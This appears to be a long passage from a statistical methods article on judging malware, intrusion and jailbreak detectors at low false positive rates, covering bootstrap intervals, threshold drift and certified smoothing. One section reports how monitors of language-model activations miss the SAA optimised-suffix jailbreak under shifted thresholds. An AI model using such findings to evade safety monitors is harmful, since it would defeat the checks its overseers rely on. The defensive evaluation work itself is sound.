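The two-part formula treats the ROC curve as a straight line near α. This approximation works reasonably well for Model A at 0.1%, but not at a target of 0.01% with the same 7,012 benign files. At 0.01%, the formula gives a TPR of 11% with an interval from −0.1% to 22%. The threshold at this target is the highest benign score, and under the Beta distribution, Model A's TPR would usually fall between 2% and 22%.

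In practice the slope is also unknown. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (Li and Yu, 2026) derives the same variance formula for randomized experiments, with the untreated group in place of the benign files. One common estimate of the slope compares the TPR slightly above and slightly below α. With the 13,917 files in the example above, Li and Yu's window extends 0.85 percentage points on each side of α. At a 0.1% target it would extend below zero, so this estimate can't be computed. Another estimate, based on the density of scores, could be computed at low rates in their simulations, but its 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 85% of the time.

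They propose a replacement for low rates:

R′(α) ≈ γ × R(α)/α, with γ = log₂(R(α)/R(α/2)).

Model A has a TPR of 27.7% at 0.1% FPR and 21.5% at 0.05%, so γ is 0.37 and the estimated slope is 103, compared with a true slope of 99.5. In Li and Yu's simulations, intervals based on slopes estimated this way contained the true value at least 95% of the time. However, even their smallest simulated sample had about 13 untreated subjects above the threshold. Here only 7 benign files are above it, and the method is untested with so few.

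When only a few false positives are allowed, an exact test can at least show whether a detector does better than guessing. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, apply one to membership inference attacks, which are attempts to tell whether a record was in a model's training data. They calculate the chance that random guessing would find as many training records as the attack did before making the permitted number of mistakes.

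Suppose a test uses 1,000 training records and 1,000 others, with the FPR set at 0.1%, which allows one false positive. Random guessing has about a 6% chance of finding at least four training records before that false positive, and a 3% chance of finding at least five. A TPR of 0.4% could therefore be luck, even though it is four times the FPR. The formula in Preen and Smith's paper omits a factor and can give negative probabilities, so anyone repeating the test should use the standard negative hypergeometric distribution.

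### An interval for the difference between two models

To compare a robust model with a standard one, a researcher should run both on the same files and calculate an interval for the difference in TPR. The bootstrap can include both sources of error:

1. Save both models' scores for every benign validation file and every malicious test file.
2. Draw 7,012 benign validation files with replacement, using the same draw for both models. Some files will appear several times and others not at all.
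3. Reset each model's threshold on this draw, using the original rule and target FPR.
4. Draw the malicious test files with replacement, again using the same draw for both models. Calculate each model's TPR at its new threshold and subtract one from the other.
5. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Setting both thresholds on the same benign files reduces the threshold error in the difference between the models' TPRs. Models A and B give benign files identical scores, so an unlucky sample moves both thresholds the same way. At 0.1% FPR, the threshold error in the difference is 1.5 points, but it would be 4.4 points if the researcher had set the thresholds on separate samples. Real models' scores on benign files are less similar, so using the same files would reduce the error less.

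Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026), in *Beyond ROC-AUC*, used a paired bootstrap to compare two face-matching systems on about 59,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and two million pairs of different people. At an FPR of 0.1%, ArcFace recognized 92.2% of the matching pairs and FaceNet recognized 91.4%. ArcFace was ahead in every bootstrap resample. But the photographs showed only 1,680 people, so many pairs shared a person. Ahmed and Imtiaz acknowledge that resampling pairs instead of people can make the confidence interval too narrow, and that the result should be rechecked.

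Malware tests have the same problem when researchers attack each program in several ways. The researchers should resample whole programs, keeping all the attacked versions of a program together. *trajectory-judge* (2026) does this for tests that derive several faulty records from one clean record.

More redraws make the estimated limits more precise. According to the *pROC* paper, 10,000 redraws give a fair estimate of the second significant digit, while 2,000 give a fair estimate of only the first. Ahmed and Imtiaz used 200 redraws.

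The bootstrap is unreliable for extreme counts. If a detector has no false positives in 6,999 files, every redraw also has none, and the interval contains only zero. *trajectory-judge* uses the Clopper–Pearson interval instead in such cases. Thresholds set at the highest benign score cause a similar problem. About 63% of redraws contain the highest-scoring benign file and so reproduce the original threshold, and no redraw can produce a higher one.

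### Overlapping intervals and McNemar's test

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their separate intervals overlap. If they don't overlap, the difference is usually real, but if they do, the question is still open. Suppose a robust detector catches 700 of 1,000 malicious files and a standard one catches 670. Their separate 95% intervals are about 67–73% and 64–70%, which overlap. Whether the difference of 3 points is convincing depends on how often the detectors disagree:

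| Files caught only by robust model | Files caught only by standard model | 95% interval for the difference | McNemar's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1.4 to 4.6 points | p < 0.001 |
| 230 | 200 | −1.1 to 7.1 points | p = 0.16 |

McNemar's test uses only the files on which the models disagree. If the two detectors had the same TPR, each of these files would be equally likely to favor either one. A split of 50 to 20 would then be very unlikely, but 230 to 200 would not. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) gives an example from software security, where a new method beat the old one on 13 cases and lost on 7. The p-value was 0.26, so a split at least that uneven would happen about a quarter of the time by chance.

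McNemar's test treats both thresholds as fixed, so it leaves out the threshold error. In the earlier example, two identical detectors had thresholds with realised FPRs of 0.8% and 1.2% and TPRs of 54% and 60%. With 6,905 malicious files, the second detector would catch about 400 more than the first, and the test would give overwhelming evidence of a difference. The detectors do differ at those thresholds, but the models are equally good. To compare models at an equal FPR, researchers need the bootstrap that resets the thresholds.

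*StrictPRMBench* (2026) explains that the bootstrap and the exact McNemar test can also disagree when two models differ on very few examples. If two detectors differ on only 5 of 1,000 files and all 5 favor the robust one, a bootstrap with fixed thresholds gives an interval of about 0.1 to 1.0 points, which excludes zero, but the exact test gives p = 0.06. *StrictPRMBench* doesn't let either result override the other, but the exact test seems the better guide when the detectors differ on so few files.

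### Training runs and repeated comparisons

All the intervals so far describe particular trained models. Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, which researchers control with a number called a seed. A different seed would give a different model, so a claim that robust training improves detection should allow for variation between runs.

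Detection rates at a fixed threshold can vary much more between random splits of the data than the area under the curve does. Deng repeated an experiment on factory images with three random splits of the normal images. Each split changed both the detector's reference images and the 150 images used to set its threshold. For one detector, the area under the curve varied by only about 0.006, but the share of 33 defective images that it flagged ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

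Researchers shouldn't pool the results from all their runs as if each run had used new test files. Five runs on the same 1,000 files give 5,000 results from only 1,000 distinct files. *SNAP-UQ* (2025) avoids this mistake by calculating an interval for each run and averaging the intervals, but the average still covers only the error from the test files. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) keeps the trained detectors fixed during the bootstrap and reports the variation between runs separately, arguing that a single combined figure would measure neither kind of variation.

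Separate figures are clearest for a reader who will use one of the released models. For a claim about the training method, the main interval should include the variation between runs. If five pairs of runs give differences in TPR with a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% interval for the average difference is about ±5 points, however many test files there are. This interval still leaves out errors common to all the runs, such as those caused by an unusual validation set.

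Making many comparisons also raises the chance of a false finding. A researcher who tests two equally good models under four attacks at three FPRs makes 12 comparisons. If these were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one 95% interval excluded zero. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. Deng applied it to nine tests of whether detectors were responding to the actual defects, lowering the p-value cutoff from 0.05 to 0.0056. Three of the nine tests had p-values below 0.05, but only one remained significant after the correction.

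The correction is stricter than necessary when the comparisons are closely related, as they are for neighbouring points on an ROC curve. Li and Yu instead simulate how the errors at different points vary together and widen the whole band just enough. They applied this to an experiment in Ecuador that gave students lottery tickets for finishing online lessons. The share of these students who studied more than three quarters of the comparison group did was 2.6 percentage points higher than it would have been with no effect. The interval for this difference was 0.3 to 4.9 points when calculated separately and −0.9 to 6.1 when taken from the band. A researcher could use the narrower interval if they chose the FPR in advance, but not if they found the difference by looking along the curve.

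### When partial area is steadier

The average TPR over part of the ROC curve, known as the partial area, isn't always steadier than the TPR at a single point. For Model A with 7,012 benign files, the standard deviation from the benign sample is:

| Measure | Error from benign sample |
|---|---|
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 3.8 points |
| Average TPR from 0 to 0.1% FPR | 3.7 points |
| Average TPR from 0 to 1% FPR | 2.0 points |
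| TPR at 1% FPR | 1.8 points |

The detection rate averaged over FPRs up to 1% is much steadier than the rate at 0.1%, but slightly less steady than the rate at 1%. An average up to only 0.1% is almost no steadier than the rate at 0.1%, because both depend on the same few high-scoring benign files. Partial area therefore helps most when an operator could accept any FPR in a fairly wide range and the benign sample is too small to give a steady detection rate at the low end of that range.

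A partial area under the ROC curve doesn't show the TPR at the operator's threshold, and it can be larger for the model that detects less malware there. From 0 to 5% FPR, Model B's average TPR is 68% and Model A's is 66%, but A catches more malware at 5% FPR.

Partial areas also come in several versions. Model A's area from 0 to 1% FPR is 0.0044 as a raw area, 0.44 as an average TPR, and 0.72 on a common scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Ahmed and Imtiaz list further versions that give each tenfold range of FPR equal weight. In their face-matching test, ArcFace had the larger partial area at low FPRs, but FaceNet was ahead (0.960 against 0.955) on a version that weighted the three tenfold ranges from 0.1% to 100% equally. Researchers should state the range, the weighting and the scale, and also report the TPR at the intended FPR.

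### Intervals reconstructed from published papers

Readers can often calculate an interval that a paper leaves out if the paper gives counts. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning*, attempted this for intrusion detectors that use quantum computing, mostly in simulation. They started from 25 articles chosen by an earlier survey, included 21, and could examine the methods of 15. They found no explicit numerical target for a low FPR in any of those 15. Many were feasibility studies, so the researchers don't treat the missing targets as a failure. But without a target set in advance, a low measured FPR only describes what happened on the test data.

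Five articles yielded 24 operating points. Ten were training results, according to the original article. Four came from an article by Payares and Martinez-Santos that described adjustments made after inspecting the test data, and four more had percentages but no counts. That left six points from two articles for the main analysis, and nobody could confirm that the test data for those six had been independent.

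Payares and Martinez-Santos's best detector shows why the number of false positives and the way the threshold was set both matter. It had 2 false positives in 442 benign examples, a measured FPR of 0.45%. If the threshold had been fixed in advance, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the FPR would be 1.42%, but the threshold was adjusted, so the data don't establish even that limit.

Of the six remaining points, only Kim and Madhavi's detector had an upper limit below 1%. It had 12 false positives in 6,000 benign examples, for an FPR of 0.20% and an upper limit of 0.32%. None of the six could support a claim of 0.1%. The largest benign sample had 9,251 examples, so a detector with no false positives on it would still have an upper limit of 0.03%.

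The other five points came from Elsedimy and colleagues, who compared a quantum model with four conventional ones. The quantum model had 308 false positives, compared with 636 for the strongest conventional model, a random forest, but it missed 716 of 11,332 attacks, compared with 685. The confidence intervals for their false positive rates don't overlap, at about 3.0–3.7% for the quantum model and 6.4–7.4% for the random forest.

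The 31 extra missed attacks are harder to judge. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues couldn't run McNemar's test, because the article doesn't give the predictions for each attack or confirm that both models were tested on the same attacks. The published totals are compatible with a p-value of about 0.003, if the random forest alone caught 66 attacks and the quantum model alone caught 35, but also with 0.34, if those numbers were 516 and 485.

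## Thresholds that fail on a different benign population

The intervals and safety margins described so far account for a small benign sample, but not for a change in the benign inputs. A threshold set on validation data keeps its guarantee only if later benign inputs are exchangeable with the validation ones, meaning that if all of them were sorted by score, a later input would be as likely as a validation input to land at any given rank. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which presents a detector for maliciously altered images, derives its limit on false alarms from this condition and warns that the limit doesn't hold under a shift. New users, a retrained classifier, or a change in input preprocessing can break the condition. In each case, the operator needs benign data from the new setting to reset the threshold.

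### How a small shift multiplies a low FPR

Model A's benign scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 3.09 gives it an FPR of 0.1%. If the benign population changes and the mean rises to 0.3, the threshold is only 2.79 standard deviations above the mean, and the FPR rises to 0.26%. The detector raises 2.6 times as many false alarms, although a benign file from the new population outscores one from the old population only 58% of the time.

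The same shift does more damage at lower targets:

| Target FPR | Threshold | FPR after the shift | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 8.9% | 1.8 times |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.1% | 2.1 times |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.26% | 2.6 times |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.031% | 3.1 times |
| 0.001% | 4.26 | 0.0037% | 3.7 times |

A wider spread of benign scores can raise the FPR more than a higher mean can. If the mean stayed at 0 and the standard deviation rose to 1.2, the FPR would increase from 0.1% to 0.5%.

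The 0.3 shift barely changes common metrics. The area under Model A's ROC curve falls from 96% to 94%. The model's TPR at the old threshold stays at 28% because the malware scores haven't moved, so a paper that reported only the TPR would show no change.

Real shifts can be much larger. Xiao set DonkeyRail's threshold on 192 legitimate replies, none of which it flagged, and then applied the same threshold to new legitimate tasks with different request wording and source formats. DonkeyRail flagged 15 of 192 replies from one language model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from another (35.9%). For the first model, raising the threshold to the calibrated level had also reduced the number of attacks it detected from 11 of 19 to 1.

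### Jailbreak detectors on curated and real prompts

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how well thresholds transfer for detectors that use a language model's internal states. MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of stored benign and malicious prompts. GradSafe makes a similar comparison using gradients, HiddenDetect looks for internal signs of refusal, and a linear probe classifies the activations directly. For comparison, the researchers included perplexity, which measures how improbable the text itself is.

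They set each threshold for a 5% FPR in two ways. One used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and the other used about 1,000 prompts from ToxicChat, which real people had typed to a chatbot. They measured the realised FPR on 500 other ToxicChat prompts and averaged the TPR over twelve types of jailbreak. They also tested a 1% target using only thresholds from real users' prompts. These are the results for the language model Llama-2, with every FPR measured on ToxicChat:

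| Detector | Curated threshold, 5% target | Real-user threshold, 5% target | Real-user threshold, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 96.5% TPR at 23.6% FPR | 57.0% at 5.4% | 12.5% at 1.4% |
| Linear probe | 95.4% TPR at 19.8% FPR | 70.5% at 4.0% | 36.3% at 1.2% |
| GradSafe | 77.5% TPR at 7.8% FPR | 69.7% at 4.4% | 22.0% at 1.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 62.0% TPR at 7.8% FPR | 48.8% at 4.4% | 7.9% at 1.2% |
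| Perplexity | 34.3% TPR at 16.2% FPR | 25.2% at 6.0% | 17.1% at 0.6% |

On Llama-2, the ranking changed with the thresholds. MTK was first with curated thresholds, 19 points ahead of GradSafe, but it also had three times as many false alarms. With thresholds set on real users' prompts, MTK was third, 13 points behind GradSafe.

On Llama-3, the order at the 5% target stayed the same. MTK's TPR fell from 93.3% to 74.2%, the probe's from 88.0% to 68.3% and GradSafe's from 85.6% to 64.6%. With curated thresholds, their realised FPRs were 11.6%, 12.4% and 11.0%, all far above the target but close enough to each other that none of the three had much of an advantage.

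The order changed on both models at the 1% target, where the linear probe came first with 36.3% on Llama-2 and 41.6% on Llama-3. MTK fell to 17.4% on Llama-3. The benign population was the same at both targets, so the order changed because the ROC curves cross.

Tehabsim and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the detectors, partly because they had to adapt HiddenDetect for the test. The warning doesn't affect comparisons between a single detector's two 5% thresholds, since only the threshold changed.

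The researchers estimate that with a sample of only 200 curated prompts, chance alone could produce an FPR of about 9%, so the 7.8% results for GradSafe and HiddenDetect are weak evidence of a shift. MTK's realised FPRs were higher, between 11.6% and 27.2% on the four language models tested. Its FPR was lower when the researchers set its threshold on equally small ToxicChat samples instead of the Dolly sample, so sample size doesn't explain the failure.

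The curated thresholds were also tested on WildChat, another collection of real conversations, where 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model had false positive rates above 5%. Thresholds set on either ToxicChat or WildChat transferred better to the other, though not exactly.

A shift in the benign population can also make a detector flag too few inputs. On the language model Mistral, HiddenDetect with its curated threshold had a realised FPR of only 2.6% on ToxicChat and caught 3.7% of the jailbreaks. With the ToxicChat threshold, it caught 9.4%.

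### Thresholds borrowed from substitute models

Thresholds can also fail when the inputs stay the same but the model changes. This happens in membership inference, which tries to identify the records a model was trained on. Those records are the positives, and other records correspond to benign inputs. To test a record, the LiRA attack trains many substitute models, some with that record and some without, then checks which group the target model's confidence on the record resembles more.

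Researchers usually set LiRA's threshold with the target model's own scores and the true membership labels, which a real attacker wouldn't have. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) trained 256 models in each configuration, treated each in turn as the target, and compared the usual threshold with the median threshold from the other 255.

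The next table shows their results with substitute thresholds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Regularised models were trained with extra measures against overfitting, and pretrained ones started from a model already trained on other images. Precision, the share of flagged records that really are training records, depends on how common training records are among those the attacker tests.

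| Target models | Nominal FPR | Realised FPR (mean ± standard deviation) | Precision if 10% are training records | Precision if 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | 0.001% | 0.002 ± 0.003% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Regularised | 0.001% | 0.033 ± 0.466% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Regularised and pretrained | 0.001% | 0.017 ± 0.045% | 70.8% | 49.1% |
| Overfitted | 0.1% | 0.101 ± 0.022% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
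| Regularised | 0.1% | 0.189 ± 0.871% | 72.8% | 21.6% |
| Regularised and pretrained | 0.1% | 0.112 ± 0.056% | 37.3% | 5.2% |

With thresholds from the target's own data, the realised FPR at nominal 0.001% was zero, and precision was 100% for every type of model. This was guaranteed because each target had about 25,000 records outside its training data. Since 0.001% of 25,000 is a quarter of a record, the threshold had to be higher than the scores of all these records.

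At a nominal FPR of 0.1%, the source of the threshold mattered much less. When 1% of records were training records, precision for overfitted models was 51.3% with the target's own threshold and 51.2% with the substitute threshold. For regularised models, the reported TPR of 2.7% implies a precision of about 22% with the target's own threshold, almost the same as the 21.6% in the table. Precision is low for these models mainly because their TPR is low and training records are rare.

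The regularised models' average FPR of 0.033% also hides a lopsided distribution across targets. One target with an FPR near 7.5% and 255 with FPRs around 0.004% would produce almost exactly the reported mean and standard deviation. An attacker facing that one target would get thousands of times more false alarms than planned.

Jebreel and colleagues explain that regularisation brings the scores of training records and other records closer together, so the most extreme scores depend more on the particular model. The effect wasn't universal. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, regularised models had a realised FPR of 0.002% at a nominal 0.001%, against 0.003% for overfitted ones. Even on CIFAR-10, the regularised models' realised FPR was 0.002% when LiRA used one variance estimate for all records.

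### Why robust and standard models may drift apart

Robust training, like regularisation, can change which features raise a model's scores and how far the highest benign scores lie from the rest. New benign inputs may then affect one model's scores much more than another's. For example, when Moon and colleagues tested intrusion detectors on the CLEARSCOPE dataset, previously unseen network connections caused most of one model's false alarms. A model that gave those connections less weight would have raised fewer.

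The validation data can also be unusually similar to the data used to build a model. MTK and the linear probe both used Dolly prompts as examples of benign input. Tehabsim and colleagues removed those exact prompts from the validation data, but other Dolly prompts still scored lower than real users' prompts, which made the thresholds too low. The same could happen if a robust model's developers added training data from the same source as the validation set.

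Suppose a standard model and a robust one both behave exactly like Model A on validation data, with thresholds set at 0.1% FPR. On later data, the standard model's scores stay the same, but the robust model's scores rise by 0.3 for both benign files and malware.

| | Realised FPR | TPR | TPR under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.10% | 28% | 6% |
| Robust model, old threshold | 0.26% | 39% | 10% |
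| Robust model, threshold reset | 0.10% | 28% | 6% |

With the old thresholds, the robust model seems better on both unaltered and attacked malware. The whole advantage comes from its extra false alarms.

The most direct evidence suggests that such differences aren't inevitable. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) compared ordinary malware detectors with ones trained against PGD or FGSM, a simpler one-step attack. The researchers set thresholds on validation data and measured the FPR in each test period, using EMBER2018 and an internal dataset. The realised FPRs were very similar across training methods. In a few periods the FPR was much higher than usual, but it rose for every model. The researchers concluded that TPRs at these thresholds could safely be compared. This is good evidence for two kinds of adversarial training on malware, but other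 defences or kinds of input could behave differently, and measuring the realised FPRs takes little work.

Li and colleagues set the thresholds for their nine detectors on benign files from the source dataset and applied those thresholds to malware from five later months. Their 16,000 benign files had no dates, so they assumed that benign software stayed the same over time. They set aside a quarter of those files for testing on the target data, but measured only attack success rate, TPR on unaltered malware and computing cost. They could also have measured each detector's realised FPR on those 4,000 files to check whether the detectors still operated at the same FPR.

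### Checking for drift

A researcher can check for unequal drift without running any attacks by measuring each model's realised FPR, at its validation threshold, on two new sets of benign inputs. One set should come from a later period and the other from a different source, such as another company's computers or another chat service. The researcher should report the FPR for each set separately, because an overall rate can hide large differences, as it did for the eight test periods in Wang's study.

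Choosing a threshold on pooled data can also hide differences between datasets. For Fomin's probe, the threshold with the best F1 score was 0.01 on all the datasets together, but as high as 0.73 on individual datasets.

*CyberCane* (2026), a paper on phishing detection, sets thresholds using only legitimate mail from the original source and reports the realised FPR on mail from the new source. It also tests whether a stricter threshold is enough on its own, either by aiming for a quarter of the permitted FPR or by setting the threshold at the highest validation score. In the normal-distribution example above, aiming for a quarter of 0.1% would keep the FPR within the limit after the 0.3 shift, at 0.07%. But it would also lower Model A's TPR from 28% to 16%, and a shift of 0.5 would still raise the FPR to 0.14%.

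The FPR measured on the new data needs a confidence interval too. Many of the emails in *CyberCane* are rewrites of the same original, so *CyberCane* resampled them in groups, which gave FPR intervals about twice as wide as Clopper–Pearson intervals.

If the realised FPRs differ, the researcher should reset every model's threshold on part of the new benign data and repeat the comparison on the rest. *USAD* (2026) does something similar for a method that looks for attacked images in batches. A threshold set on CIFAR-10 was sensitive to harmless differences in CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar images, so the paper also measures the detection rate with the FPR on CIFAR-10.1 limited to 1%, 3% and 5%.

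It's best to publish the results at the old and new thresholds side by side, since only those at the old thresholds show what an operator would experience before noticing the shift.

### What resetting the threshold can repair

Operators can also reset thresholds after a detector's release. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, describes a way to do this whenever a vendor retrains a model. The method uses benign scores to convert the model's raw scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 means a 1% FPR and 0.5 means 0.1%. Customers can then keep the same setting across versions.

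Berlin tested the method on credit card transactions. On 139,315 legitimate ones that hadn't been used to fit the scale, the realised FPRs were 1.02% for the 1% target and 0.1005% for the 0.1% target. These transactions came from the same dataset as the fitting data, so the test shows that the scale is accurate when the population doesn't change. Berlin notes that a change in legitimate behaviour would alter the FPR at every threshold, whatever the calibration method. Cisco, which released the software, also says the method doesn't replace fresh benign data or monitoring for drift.

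Resetting the threshold can restore the FPR but not the separation between the classes. After the 0.3 shift in benign scores, Model A needs a threshold of 3.39 to return to a 0.1% FPR. At that threshold, its TPR falls from 28% to 19%, and its TPR under attack falls from 6% to 3%.

The losses can be concentrated in one type of attack. Tehabsim and colleagues tested SAA, a jailbreak that adds an optimised string to the end of a harmful request. With the threshold from real users' prompts, MTK on Llama-2 caught 11.4% of the SAA prompts at a realised FPR of 5.4%. It would have caught all of them at an FPR of 7.6%. On Llama-3 it caught 0.2%, even though the area under its ROC curve for SAA was 0.918.

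Fixing such a gap requires changing the detector. The researchers replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with ones that resembled SAA and reset the threshold. On Llama-3, the TPR for SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, but the average TPR for the other eleven jailbreak types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the TPR for both SAA and the other types.

A new threshold may also fail to fix false alarms on particular programs, because a program with a very high score stays above any useful threshold. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) instead updates the malware detector each time the detector wrongly flags a customer's program. With these updates, the MalConv detector made between one and five errors on a sequence of 58 difficult benign files, depending on their order. The updates also changed the balance between FPR and TPR, so the paper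 proposes sending the changed weights back to the vendor, who could reset the threshold to a 0.1% FPR.

Each threshold reset also depends on correctly labelled benign data, which may be hard to get from live traffic. Suppose that 0.1% of the inputs labelled benign are undetected attacks with the highest scores in the sample. A threshold set to flag 0.1% of the sample would then flag only those attacks. The true FPR would be close to zero, and the detector would miss any attack that scored below the threshold.

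## Calibrating a certified classifier

The methods so far assume that the detector gives each input one score and compares it with one threshold. A smoothed detector has two thresholds, and both affect its FPR and its certified radii, so resetting the FPR also changes the certificates. RS-Del, the smoothing method that Huang and colleagues applied to malware, is a good example because they varied both thresholds and reported the results.

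### From a file to a certificate

RS-Del's base model is MalConv, the neural network that reads raw bytes. The researchers train it on files with most of their bytes deleted, since a normally trained model does badly on such fragments. The smoothed detector then processes a file in five steps:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the file, deleting each byte of each copy with probability p_del. At 99.5% deletion, a copy of a one-megabyte file keeps about 5,000 bytes.
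2. Run the base model on every copy. A copy that scores above the base threshold counts as a vote for malware, and any other copy as a vote for benign.
3. Compare the share of malware votes with the vote threshold. If the share reaches the threshold, the decision is malware. Otherwise it is benign.
4. Make 4,000 new copies and count the votes for the class chosen in step 3. From this count, calculate a lower confidence limit for the true vote share, which is the share that an unlimited number of copies would give.
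5. If the lower limit is below the share that this class needs, abstain. Otherwise, use the limit to calculate the certified radius.

Step 4 needs new copies because the first 1,000 decided the class, and counting them again would favour lucky votes.

### The radius formula

Suppose an attacker changes r bytes of a file. If a copy loses all r of them, it is identical to a copy of the original file, and the base model gives it the same score. This happens with probability p_del^r, so the change can affect at most a share 1 − p_del^r of the votes.

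Let μ be the lower limit on the vote share and ν the share needed for the decision. The decision is safe as long as μ − (1 − p_del^r) is at least ν. The largest whole number r that satisfies this is

r = ⌊log(1 + ν − μ) / log p_del⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Huang and colleagues prove that the same radius also covers inserted and deleted bytes, in any mixture.

When the vote is unanimous, μ is 1 and the formula becomes log ν / log p_del, which is the maximum for any file. At 99.5% deletion and a vote threshold of 50%, this maximum is 138 bytes for both classes. At a vote threshold of 5%, a malware decision needs only 5% of the votes, and its maximum rises to 597 bytes. A benign decision then needs 95% of the votes, so its maximum falls to 10 bytes.

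Because the vote share is estimated from a sample of copies, the radius always falls slightly short of its maximum. If all 4,000 copies agree, the 95% lower limit on the vote share is 99.93%, and the radius at a 50% vote threshold is 137 bytes instead of 138. The median radius in the experiment is also 137 bytes.

### Two thresholds set one false positive rate

Lowering either the base threshold or the vote threshold can only add flags. If the base model flags 10% of a benign file's copies, the file passes at a 50% vote threshold but causes a false alarm at 5%. Many pairs of thresholds give the same FPR, so researchers have to fix one threshold before calibrating the other. Huang and colleagues fixed the vote threshold first and then adjusted the base threshold.

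A researcher who saves every copy's score can calibrate the base threshold without the repeated search that Pfrommer and colleagues used. At a 5% vote threshold with 1,000 copies, the detector flags a file exactly when the file's 50th-highest copy score is above the base threshold. That one number can serve as the file's score:

1. Find the 50th-highest copy score of every benign validation file.
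2. Sort the files by this number.
3. Apply the usual rule. With 7,012 files and a 0.5% target, the 36th-highest number becomes the base threshold.

For a 10% vote threshold, the researcher would use each file's 100th-highest score instead. The earlier formulas for sampling error and safety margins apply unchanged, because the smoothed detector now has one score per file and one threshold. This method requires storing about seven million scores.

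The detector must use the same number of copies in deployment as it did in calibration. Suppose the base model flags 3% of a benign file's copies in the long run. At a 5% vote threshold, a vote over 1,000 copies would almost never flag this file, but a vote over 100 copies would flag it 18% of the time.

### Lowering the vote threshold

Huang and colleagues tested several vote thresholds on their first dataset, Sleipnir2, at 99.5% deletion. They reset the base threshold for each one to keep the false positive rate at 0.5%. The limits in brackets are for a perfect vote.

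| Vote threshold | Missed malware | Median radius for malware (limit) | Median radius for benign files (limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8% | 137 (138) | 137 (138) |
| 10% | 6.8% | 455 (459) | 20 (21) |
| 5% | 6.6% | 578 (597) | 10 (10) |
| 1% | 7.1% | 582 (918) | 1 (2) |
| 0.5% | 6.9% | 506 (1,057) | 0 (0) |

Lowering the vote threshold from 50% to 5% more than quadrupled the median radius for malware without increasing misses or false alarms. It also made the radius for benign files much smaller, which matters little when attackers only want malware to pass. The gains stopped below 5%, and at 0.5% the median was less than half its limit.

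A simple example shows why. Suppose the copies of any one file have normally distributed scores with standard deviation 0.5, and that the averages for benign files have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One malicious file has an average of 4.6, a value chosen to give radii close to the reported medians. Ignoring sampling error, the results are:

| Vote threshold | FPR if the base threshold stays at 2.58 | Base threshold for 0.5% FPR | Malicious file's copies flagged | Its certified radius |
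|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 2.58 | 100.0% | 138 |
| 10% | 2.6% | 3.22 | 99.7% | 453 |
| 5% | 4.0% | 3.40 | 99.2% | 567 |
| 1% | 7.9% | 3.74 | 95.7% | 587 |
| 0.5% | 9.9% | 3.86 | 93.0% | 515 |

The second column shows why the FPR must be reset after every change of vote threshold. Without a reset, lowering the threshold from 50% to 5% would produce eight times as many false alarms, and part of any increase in radius would come from the higher FPR.

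After the reset, the detector in this example flags the same files in every row, those with an average of at least 2.58. Something similar probably kept the miss rate near 7% in the real experiment.

The higher base threshold also reduces the malicious file's share of the votes. The quantity inside the logarithm, 1 + ν − μ, is the vote threshold plus the share of copies that the base model doesn't flag, and the radius shrinks as this sum grows. Lowering the vote threshold from 1% to 0.5% takes half a percentage point off the sum, but the unflagged share rises by almost three points. The same seems to have happened in RS-Del. Its reported medians imply that the lower limit on the vote share for a typical malicious file was about 99.5% at a 5% vote threshold, 96% at 1% and 93% at 0.5%.

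The best vote threshold depends on the radius that the researcher wants to certify. In the example, these are the lowest averages at which a malicious file gets a certificate:

| Vote threshold | For 128 bytes | For 500 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.54 | impossible |
| 25% | 3.21 | impossible |
| 5% | 3.43 | 4.33 |
| 1% | 3.72 | 4.47 |

At a radius of 128 bytes, a 25% vote threshold certifies the most malware, and a 1% threshold certifies less than the standard 50%. At 500 bytes, 5% is the best of the four thresholds. Researchers should therefore choose the radius first, then pick the vote threshold using validation data.

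### What overall accuracy hides

Smoothing with 99.5% deletion lowered accuracy on Sleipnir2 by only 2.4 percentage points. But the smoothed and unsmoothed models both had an FPR of 0.5%, so nearly all the extra errors were missed malware. The number of missed malicious files rose from about 124 to 470 out of 6,905 in the test set (1.8% to 6.8%).

The second dataset, VTFeed, contains files submitted to the scanning service VirusTotal over two weeks in 2020. Its test set has 13,926 benign and 13,906 malicious files. Huang and colleagues give only the accuracy for this dataset, but the known FPR makes it possible to estimate the misses with and without 97% deletion:

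1. At a 0.5% FPR, each model raises about 70 false alarms.
2. The unsmoothed model's accuracy of 98.9% means about 306 errors in 27,832 files. That leaves 236 missed malicious files, or 1.7%.
3. The smoothed model's accuracy of 92.1% means about 2,199 errors. That leaves 2,129 missed malicious files, or 15.3%.

The second estimate is slightly uncertain because the smoothed detector abstained on 0.9% of the files, and the accuracy figure presumably counts abstentions as errors. If all the abstentions were on benign files, the detector would have missed 13.5% of the malware. Either way, smoothing provided a median radius of 22 bytes but made the detector miss at least eight times as much malware.

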